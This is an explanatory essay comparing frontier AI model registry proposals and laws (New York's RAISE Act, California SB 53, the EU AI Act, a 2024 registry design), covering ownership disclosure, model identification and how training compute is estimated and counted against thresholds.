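# What a frontier AI model registry should record and when registrations are updated

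## What a frontier model registry is and which ones exist

A frontier AI model registry is a government-held record of the most capable AI models and the companies that make them. Developers file a fixed set of facts with a public authority. Governments already run registries for medicines, chemicals, nuclear sources and ordinary companies. For example, under the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, any firm that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data.

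*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to apply the idea to AI. It proposes a central database of ordinary commercial facts and safety facts about each frontier model. It begins by objecting that governments know only what developers volunteer about these models.

### How a model is made, and why its record goes out of date

A developer begins with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In pre-training, software feeds the network text and other data. The network predicts the next fragment of text (a token), and the software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute.

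Next, the developer fine-tunes the model, training the same network further on a smaller set of chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. After testing, the developer may release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download and run.

Developers keep changing models after release. They fine-tune again, retrain, add data and build new products on top, sometimes under the old name. McKernon and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was already a family of eight models when it was published, with sizes that spanned three orders of magnitude. By 2024, at least fifty models could be called GPT-3, and the public had access to only some of them. A model's circumstances can also change while its weights stay the same. A developer might relax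 the security around an old model, or open it to new customers, years after launch.

An entry is everything the registry holds on one model or one developer. An update trigger is a date or event that requires the developer to change the entry, such as a calendar deadline, a sale of the company, or a new version much larger than the last.

To register a model, the developer files the facts about it but does not need official approval before releasing it. A licence, by contrast, is permission that an authority grants before an activity starts and can refuse or withdraw.

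McKernon and colleagues want registration kept separate from licensing. They argue that AI safety tests and security standards were too immature in 2024 for officials to approve or reject models with any confidence, so a light tracking system should come first. They also deny that a registry is a "foot in the door" for heavy regulation, but their list of things a registry could later support includes licensing, restricted access to the strongest models and mandatory off switches. These positions don't contradict each other, though the list gives developers some reason to doubt that registration will remain a formality.

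### The rules in force, the rules on paper

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Large frontier developers must file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. These developers are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. The governor's office announced the opening of an online filing portal on 10 November 2026, in a release carried as SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The department directs companies to register by 1 January,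 according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must.

New York's requirement is in substance registration, though it resembles a licence condition. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. But the section gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, and the penalty it sets for a missing one is a daily fine.

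California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York's law, and the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The state's Office of Emergency Services oversees SB 53. The law has no counterpart to New York's disclosure statement, so a developer in California publishes documents and reports incidents but does not register. Illinois's SB 315, which The Paypers describes as similar but with independent audits added, takes effect at the start of 2027.

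The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from their uses. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to keep technical documentation of these models for regulators. It also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of models above the EU threshold must notify the European Commission, which publishes a list of systemic-risk models. These duties have applied since August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet them and includes a standard form for documenting a model.

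The closest thing to a US federal registry was a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in September 2024. It was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The proposed rule would have required developers to report each quarter on their activities and their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

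China established its algorithm filing system in provisions of 2021, which it extended in 2022 and 2023. Providers must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their algorithms generate new content or have what the rules call "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The filing covers basic information such as the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment. McKernon and colleagues interpret its main purpose as managing the effect of generative AI on public opinion. The requirement does not depend on compute, so the provider of a small recommendation feed may have to file.

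The 2024 registry design by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Gillian Hadfield has no legal force, but it is the most useful standard for comparing registries because it describes a whole entry, including the developer's legal name, training compute and data, test results, and security. Developers would register their models before public release. Governments would fine those who did not, and would require businesses that use frontier models to check that the models are registered.

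### Which models the 2024 design would catch

The designers would have preferred to select models by what they can do. They judged capability tests too weak for that and fell back on proxies. A model would enter the registry if it met any one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning those the model actually uses for a given token (many large models switch on only part of the network at a time);
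- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model learned mainly from data on a high-risk field or has demonstrably lowered the barrier to entry in one.

The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological sequence data and biological weapons or design tools, cybersecurity, and the ability of an AI system to copy, adapt or improve itself.

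The thresholds were examples, chosen to exclude every model released before January 2024 and include the next generation. According to figures the designers cite, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra then led on compute, with an estimated 10^25 operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B led on data, with 1.6 × 10^13 tokens. The general thresholds were therefore roughly ten times the highest compute figure and six times the highest data figure. The 10^23 threshold came from the Biden order, which applied it to models trained mainly on biological sequences.

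Compute already reflects both size and data, but separate size and data thresholds cover models that the general compute threshold would miss. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six operations per active parameter per token. A model trained on 10^14 tokens therefore reaches 10^26 operations only if it has at least about 170 billion active parameters. The data threshold covers smaller models trained on that much data. Similarly, a model with a trillion active parameters stays below 10^26 operations until it has trained on about 17 trillion tokens, but the size threshold covers it before then. Without these two thresholds, a developer could escape coverage by accident or on purpose.

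The high-risk condition is probably the broadest. Its compute threshold is a thousandth of the general one, and a general-purpose model qualifies once someone shows that it makes cyberattacks easier. The condition therefore relies on capability tests that the designers considered unready, at least for models that were not trained mainly on high-risk data. The designers also expected to keep revising all the thresholds, because better algorithms make models more capable with the same compute, data and size.

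### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Who files | With whom | Entry threshold | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | DIGIT, Department of Financial Services | More than 10^26 operations, fine-tuning included, and over $500 million in revenue | Portal open; law takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with added duties for large ones | Own website; incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services | Same compute and revenue lines as New York | In force since January 2026 |
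| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | European Commission | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Duties apply since August 2025; Code of Practice voluntary |
| US Commerce Department (BIS) rule | Developers of the largest models | BIS | More than 10^26 operations | Proposed only; its executive order revoked |
| China, algorithm filing | Providers of content-generating or opinion-shaping algorithms | Cyberspace Administration of China | No compute line | In force |
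| 2024 design | Developers, before public release | National government | Any of the four conditions above | Proposal |

New York and China have registries in the everyday sense, though neither is quite a registry of frontier models. China's lists algorithms by their influence on the public, and New York's lists companies. The statement required by the New York State Senate's text covers the developer's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but not how a model was built or what it can do. Where the law requires those facts, developers publish them in reports on their own websites. DIGIT could change this, since the Act lets it set the form and content of the statement and consider further reporting requirements.

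The EU's AI Act provides for a registry in name, a database of high-risk systems sorted by use (education, policing, migration and so on), which McKernon and colleagues regard as mainly a contact directory. The Act's notification duty for systemic-risk models, together with the Commission's published list, is closer to a frontier model registry, although the Act does not call it one. California requires disclosures similar to New York's but keeps no register. The BIS rule would have created a recurring survey. Of the six, only the 2024 design is a frontier model registry in both name and substance, and no developer has to comply with it.

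### Federal bills in late 2026

Congress has not filled the gap. States were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" on 2 December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). On 18 November, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) surveyed the pending proposals on frontier model safety. It describes audits, incident reports, shutdown powers and outright bans, but no register of models.

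The bill most relevant to the state schemes is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House. It covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Whether New York's company filing counts as risk transparency is arguable. That question may become moot, because on 19 November Trahan released an outline that would let more protective state laws survive. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The full text of the revision had not been published by the end of November, so it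 could still include a filing duty.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill, which would require outside evaluators to register rather than developers. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each large developer and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Developers would publish safety plans and model reports, much as they already must in California.

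## Who owns and controls the model

A regulator can use the identity fields of an entry to find out whom to contact about a model, whom to take to court, and who has a financial or other interest in it. Much of this information is already public in company registers. McKernon and colleagues start from ordinary corporate registration, in which a company names an agent to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit or an enforcement action. They would therefore require every developer of a qualifying model to have a legally recognizable entity.

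Speed matters most after an incident, when officials need to reach someone who knows the model and can act on it. In New York, a frontier developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it will have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

Ownership also determines which rules apply, because New York counts affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold for its heavier duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. A laboratory that earns $40 million a year would fall below the threshold on its own, but not if it belonged to a retailer that earns $3 billion. The Act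 gives no percentage at which a shareholding becomes control, so it is arguable whether an investor with 40% of the shares and half the board seats controls the developer.

Governments may also want to know whether a foreign state or company can influence a developer's decisions or obtain its model weights. McKernon and colleagues include "undue influence" among the reasons for collecting organizational details, but make foreign ownership an optional field.

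### What New York's disclosure statement contains

Section 1428 of the Act sets out four groups of facts:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office it has in New York State;
- its owners, above a threshold that depends on whether the company is private or public;
- the names and contact details of a first, second and third point of contact.

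If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer. It must also list anyone who held that much of the developer or a predecessor in the preceding five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only holders of 50% or more at the time of filing and need not list former owners.

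A private developer could have as many as twenty holders at the 5% threshold, while a public developer can have at most two at the 50% threshold. Many public developers will have none, so the list may be blank. Someone with 30% of a public developer would not appear, even though that stake is often enough to carry a shareholder vote. US securities law partly fills this gap by requiring investors to report stakes above 5% in public companies, but DIGIT's staff would have to look up those reports themselves.

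If a listed group owns a laboratory outright, the 5% rule applies because the laboratory's own shares don't trade, and the 50% rule also applies because its ultimate parent is publicly traded. The Act doesn't specify which rule prevails or whether the laboratory must file both lists. It also doesn't define "beneficially own". The phrase usually refers to whoever receives the income from a share or controls its votes, even if a bank or fund holds the share in its own name. But a founder with special shares can have 10% of a company's value and most of its votes. Whether that founder appears on a public company's list depends on whether DIGIT counts value or votes.

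The statement has no field for an owner's nationality. Officials could research the nationality of the owners it names, but it names only those above the threshold. Ten investors from one country could each own 4% of a private developer, or 40% together, without any of them being listed. The Act's definition of "person" does include a group acting in concert, so the developer would have to list the ten if they coordinated, but it may not know that they do.

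The point of contact must receive inquiries from DIGIT and other government bodies. The Act doesn't require that person to be reachable at night or to have any authority over the model. According to National Law Review, the developer sets up access to the state's portal, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and then submits the disclosure. The portal's form may have fields for information the statute doesn't list.

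None of the four groups identifies a model, but a developer must renew the statement when ownership of the frontier model changes, as well as every two years and after any material change to the reported facts. An official comparing the old and new statements could not tell from the statutory fields which model had changed hands or who had bought it. The amended version is still vague on this point, although Governor Hochul complained in December 2025 that the original bill imposed duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

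A company that buys a frontier model's finished weights and runs them without further training might not have to file. The Act defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model or started to train one, so the buyer would arguably fall outside that definition, however large it was. But the penalty clause covers "any person" who operates such a model without a required filing, which gives DIGIT some basis for arguing that the buyer must file.

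### What the 2024 design would collect

McKernon and colleagues propose eight required items, five about the company and three about the model. They add twelve optional items that may be "less vital or practical to share". The table shows the main items beside New York's.

| Fact | New York statement | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and trading names | Required | Required |
| Business registration or tax number | No | Required |
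| Legal structure (corporation, partnership and so on) | No | Required |
| Addresses | Principal place of business and every New York office | Registered address and principal place of business |
| Contacts | Three named contacts | Phone, email and emergency contact |
| Owners | 5% holders if private, 50% if public | Optional |
| Former owners | Past five years, if private | No |
| Parents and subsidiaries | Only as owners above the threshold | Optional |
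| Foreign ownership percentage | No | Optional |
| Executives and board members | No | Optional |
| Model family name | No | Required |
| Name of each model version | No | Required |
| Status and release date of each version | No | Required |

The remaining optional items are revenue from the model, licences, insurance, number of employees, stock exchange listing, cybersecurity certifications, and major clients or government contracts.

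The designers seem to have some of the priorities backwards. Officials who know a company's legal name can usually look up its legal structure, but they may have much more trouble finding out who ultimately controls a private company. Yet the designers make ownership structure, parent companies and foreign ownership optional, because developers may not want to share detailed finances, client lists or personal information. They also suggest that a registry can keep sensitive fields secure, which would work for ownership too. A government would also need ownership information to apply their proposed fine, which is a percentage of the developer's annual turnover, because it can't calculate the fine until it knows whether to count a parent company's turnover.

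### Four meanings of "owner"

The first required item in the 2024 design is the legal name of the "developer/owner", as if the two were always the same. The word "owner" can refer to at least four things:

- **Legal title to the weights** is the right to sell or license them. It rests largely on contracts and trade-secret law, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all.
- **Corporate control** is the power to appoint and dismiss the developer's directors.
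- **Physical possession** means having a copy on servers that one runs. A thief could steal the weights from any such copy.
- **The power to change or withdraw the model** belongs to whoever can retrain it, restrict it or cut off its users.

Title, corporate control, possession and the power to change or withdraw a model can each belong to a different company. In an invented example, Northlight, an AI laboratory, trains a model called Lumen. To raise money, it sells the rights in the weights to Aster, a finance company, and keeps using them under an exclusive licence. Aster now has title. Boreal, an industrial group, has corporate control because it owns 60% of Northlight and appoints its board. Cirrus, a cloud company, has possession because it stores the only copies of the weights in its data centres. Northlight has the power to change or withdraw Lumen because its engineers hold the credentials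 to do so.

Which of these companies a regulator needs depends on what has gone wrong. If people are using Lumen to break into hospital networks, officials should call Northlight, which can cut off access. If Northlight doesn't answer, Cirrus can stop the servers, though it can't repair the model. If someone copies the weights, Cirrus probably has the access logs. Boreal's revenue counts towards New York's threshold, but revenue from Aster and Cirrus counts only if they share a controller with Northlight. If Aster goes bankrupt, its creditors could sell the rights in Lumen to a foreign buyer without any change in who owns Northlight.

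Northlight's statement in New York would list Northlight and Boreal, but not Aster or Cirrus. Northlight would have to renew the statement after a sale by Aster, even though none of the answers required by statute had changed.

Regulators of dangerous materials already track who possesses them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers hazardous pathogens and toxins, requires organizations to disclose which listed agents they handle, who has access to them and how they are secured. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, moved toward similar tracking by covering the ownership and security of model weights.

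The answers change again when a developer publishes the weights. The developer may keep any legal title that exists, but everyone who downloads a copy possesses that copy and can alter it. McKernon and colleagues point out that the company running a closed model can deny access until it fixes a dangerous flaw, while an open model has no single point of access to shut off. A registry form should accept "nobody" as an answer to "who can withdraw it?", because that may be true of an open model.

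A registry could record ownership and control in four short fields: the legal owner of the weights, the ultimate controller of the developer, the organizations that hold full copies, and the person who can withdraw the model. The list of organizations holding copies would need the most protection because it could help someone steal the weights.

### A real change of ownership: xAI and SpaceX

In February 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired his AI company xAI, which develops the Grok models. New York's portal had not opened, so xAI had no statement to renew, but the deal is a good test of what a registry would have to record.

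SpaceX's acquisition of xAI might not have changed xAI's legal category. If Musk controlled both companies before the acquisition, they were already affiliates under New York's definition, and SpaceX's revenue already counted towards xAI's threshold.

Who owns Grok's weights depends on how SpaceX and xAI structured their deal. If xAI survived as a subsidiary, it could still own Grok, and the registry would need to record a new parent. If SpaceX absorbed xAI, it would also have acquired the weights, and the registry would need to record a new owner for every Grok model. New York would require a renewed statement in either case, because absorption would give the model a new owner and a new parent would change the reported owners. The facts listed in the Act would not show officials whether ownership of the weights had changed.

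SpaceX also moved to sell its shares to the public. Interactive investor's *SpaceX IPO* recorded that the company had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but that the registration had not yet become effective. New York's ownership rule is different for public companies. If xAI's parent is a private SpaceX, xAI's statement to DIGIT would include anyone who had held 5% of xAI in the past five years, a period that goes back to before xAI was founded in 2023. Once SpaceX is publicly traded, the 50% rule applies and the former owners may drop off the list. They would stay on it only if xAI were still a separate private company and DIGIT applied the 5% rule to it. DIGIT's record of who financed the early Grok models could therefore depend on when SpaceX goes public.

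A fuller entry would include the date of the deal, the surviving company, its ultimate parent, and the owner of each Grok version. It would also record whether the deal changed who stored the weights and who could withdraw a model.

### Telling one model from another

Officials must identify a model before they can record who owns it. The 2024 design would require a trade name for the model family, a group of similar versions under one entry, and a unique name for each version. It would also record each version's status, such as on the market or recalled, and any release date. An entry for the invented laboratory above might list the family as Lumen, the version as Lumen 2.1 Large, the status as on the market, and the release date as 3 March 2027.

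A product name is a poor way to identify a model. One name can cover many models, as GPT-3 did, and a chatbot may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. One model can also run several products, such as a chatbot, a programming tool and another company's customer service desk. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so officials who receive an incident report that names only the product may have to ask which set of weights was running that day.

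The status field is also limited because a developer may still use a model internally after it is listed as "no longer on the market", and copies may remain on a cloud company's servers.

New York's law is weak on identifiers. Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. An incident report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. The New York State Senate's text doesn't list the model's name or version among the required elements of either report. Developers will presumably name their models anyway, but they don't have to use the same name in both reports. McKernon and colleagues hope that governments will link a registry to an incident database, which requires a shared identifier.

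The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of unique identifiers for medical devices, along with product names, models and versions, so that it can track a device throughout its life. For an AI model, software could compute an identifier, called a hash, from the file of weights. The hash changes if even one weight changes, so it would show whether two copies were identical, but not whether one model was a slightly compressed copy of another. It would also stay the same if the developer changed something outside the weights, such as by adding a safety filter, so a registry would still need version names and dates.

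## Training compute

Officials need to know how much computation went into training a registered model, because the New York, California and EU thresholds all depend on that number. Developers usually calculate it rather than measure it directly, and two competent engineers can reach different answers for the same model.

### Two ways to calculate it

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both of the usual methods. One starts from the model's design. For each token of training data, the prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights (the backward pass) takes about four, so:

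Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The guidelines give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those active parameters. If a model has 2 × 10^12 parameters and activates a quarter of them, using the total would make the result four times too high. A token counts every time the model trains on it. In one of the guidelines' examples, a developer trained a small model on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

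The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak it achieves in practice. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose Lumen, the invented model from the last section, has 5 × 10^11 active parameters and Northlight trains it on 4 × 10^13 tokens. The design method gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Northlight uses 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation, for 70 days (about 6.05 million seconds). The hardware method gives 1.21 × 10^26 operations. Both estimates exceed New York's threshold of 10^26.

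Now suppose Northlight assumes 32% utilisation and changes nothing else. The hardware method then gives 0.97 × 10^26, and Lumen no longer counts as a frontier model. An official would have no reason to question that figure without also receiving the assumptions behind it. With the assumptions, the official could see the problem, because at 32% utilisation those chips would need about 87 days to train a model of Lumen's size on that many tokens.

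Northlight might have an honest reason for using the lower figure. Developers often save memory by deleting intermediate results and recalculating them later. Monitoring software on the chips may count this repeated work, but the design formula doesn't. The guidelines exclude repeated work, so if a fifth of the operations were repeats, a reading of 40% would become 32%. New York's law doesn't mention repeated work.

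Entering the wrong peak speed can also distort the estimate, because many chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Under the guidelines, all operations count equally, whatever their precision. If Northlight trained in 8-bit and measured utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but entered the 16-bit peak speed, its compute estimate would be about half the correct figure.

An entry should state the method and every input used to estimate training compute. The European Commission comes close to requiring this in its guidelines. A provider that notifies the Commission of a model above the EU threshold should report the compute to two significant figures and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. Providers can choose their method but should document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its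 enforcement on them.

New York's Act relies on the training compute figure but doesn't require developers to include it in the disclosure statement or the public transparency report. National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but the Act doesn't require them to file it.

### What counts towards the total

The definition in the New York State Senate's text includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. California's rule is the same, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, it has a frontier model, even though neither stage crosses the threshold on its own.

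The rule is harder to apply when one company fine-tunes a model that another company published. The total compute may include the first company's training run. But New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a company that adds only a small amount probably isn't one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's separate test for such companies depends on whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

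The European Commission gives much more detail about what to count. Its general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by another model), unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10.

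Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can push a model over a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. It also generates 10^13 tokens of private synthetic data with a model that has 5 × 10^11 active parameters, and keeps one token in ten. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about two operations per active parameter per token, so this adds 10^25 operations. The EU's counting rule includes the discarded tokens, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Counting only the tokens the developer kept would bring it to 9.6 × 10^25. New York's text doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is arguable whether this is a frontier model there.

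Under the EU guidelines, developers must count discarded data but not experiments that improve a model only through what people learn from them. A failed training run that engineers restart from scratch probably falls under this exclusion, although the guidelines don't give that example. Developers can also leave out safety tests and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning.

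The guidelines' most important exclusion is the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The New York law that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered distilled models with compute costs above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text dropped that clause, so the law now covers a distilled model only if it meets the ordinary threshold.

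| Item | New York | EU guidelines | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
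| Safety tests | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Permitted error | None stated | 30% of the reported estimate | 10% of an independent assessment |

The EU's 30% margin applies to the provider's best judgement, partly because providers have to make their first estimate before pre-training begins. If Northlight reported 1.2 × 10^26 for Lumen, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 × 10^26 to 1.56 × 10^26. This range doesn't affect Lumen's status in the EU, where it would be at least eight times over the threshold, but the same margin would leave it unclear whether Lumen exceeds New York's threshold. The margin also matters for providers near the EU threshold, since an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 could turn out to be 1.04 × 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should therefore keep monitoring their actual compute.

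McKernon and colleagues set a tighter limit of 10%, measured against an independent assessment. If an assessor found that Lumen took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Northlight could report no less than 1.08 × 10^26, so its figure of 0.97 × 10^26 would fail. The limit is reasonable for a finished model, because the developer has logs of the run, but it would be harsh for a forecast. The 2024 design avoids that problem by requiring registration only before public release, when most of the training is over.

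### Parameters and architecture

The 2024 design calls for two parameter counts, the total, accurate to within 10%, and the average number of active parameters over a wide range of inputs. It sets no tolerance for the active count, which is odd because the compute formula uses that count rather than the total.

An official can check a compute figure in a minute using the active parameters and the number of training tokens. The check is approximate. The design allows a 5% error in the token count, and if it also allowed 10% for active parameters, the two together could move the result by about 15%. An official could catch a developer that reported half of its compute, but not one that underreported it by a tenth. The formula also works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model may generate many attempts at a problem for each one it learns from. McKernon and colleagues would also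 collect the total speed of the developer's computing clusters, which helps with the hardware method, but officials would still need the utilisation and the length of the run.

The architecture field would contain a short technical description of how the network is built. Developers would give:

- the general type, such as a transformer (the design behind most language models) or a mixture of experts, and any major departures from it;
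- the number and types of layers;
- any external memory or system for looking up information;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images.

The description should let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not copy it. These aims conflict because the details that explain a difference in performance may be the ones a competitor wants. The designers admit that officials would struggle to verify such descriptions and that developers would have a reason to keep them vague. The most useful detail may be the simplest one, whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts, because officials can't use its parameter count without knowing this.

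The EU already asks for much of this. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that the AI Act requires providers to document a general-purpose model's architecture and number of parameters, and that the Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form adds computational resources and energy consumption. Providers send the form to the EU's AI Office only on request, so the office doesn't automatically hold a copy for each model.

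### How well compute predicts capability

More compute generally produces a more capable model when training methods stay the same, but those methods have changed. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, while outperforming it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. OpenAI had previously increased compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken 10^27 operations in pre-training.

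Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training, the stage after pre-training. Most language models used to get about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, new methods let developers train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods can get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match an older model with $200 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because the data are limited and the saving varies with the test. Its comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 also relies on estimates. But if the saving is close to tenfold, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations and stay below New York's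 threshold.

GPT-5 was more typical than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold each year. Some of those large runs were disappointing. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly beat competitors' best models.

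These estimates cover only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A registry that followed the EU's counting rules would leave out most of those experiments, so it would show a fall in compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 even as OpenAI's total research effort grew.

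The gap between compute and capability may narrow again. Epoch AI expected GPT-6, then unreleased, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training couldn't remain a small part of the total. It cites one estimate that developers can increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that began at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their growth in reinforcement learning for at most one to two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. New York's decision to count reinforcement learning would have made almost no difference in 2023, but it matters a great deal if that stage rivals pre-training.

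Efficiency gains pose a slower, cumulative problem. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the sixtyfold rate, the same drop would take less than seven months.

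The estimates vary so widely partly because of how researchers make them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models a model's capability score as:

Capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here *k* is the gain from more compute under a fixed training recipe, and *b* is the recipe's own contribution. The researchers first estimate *k* from families of models that share a recipe, then measure how *b* rises over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute adds 10 points and better recipes add 5 points a year. Each year, developers could then reach the same score with 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times less compute. If recipes added 18 points a year, they could do it with about 60 times less. Small changes in either estimate therefore have large effects on the result. The result also depends on which models the researchers include, and they left distilled models out of their main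 analysis.

Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can keep much of a large one's ability while its own compute figure stays low. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without visibly changing the figure, because it typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). For Lumen, that would be at most about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If Northlight fine-tuned Lumen to be better at hacking, the reported total would still round to 1.2 × 10^26.

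Developers can also increase a model's abilities after training by using more compute each time it runs, for example by having it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that no existing compute threshold covers this. It suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with enough compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction in training compute surely varies by task. Repeated attempts help most when good answers are easy to tell from bad ones, as with a program that either runs or doesn't.

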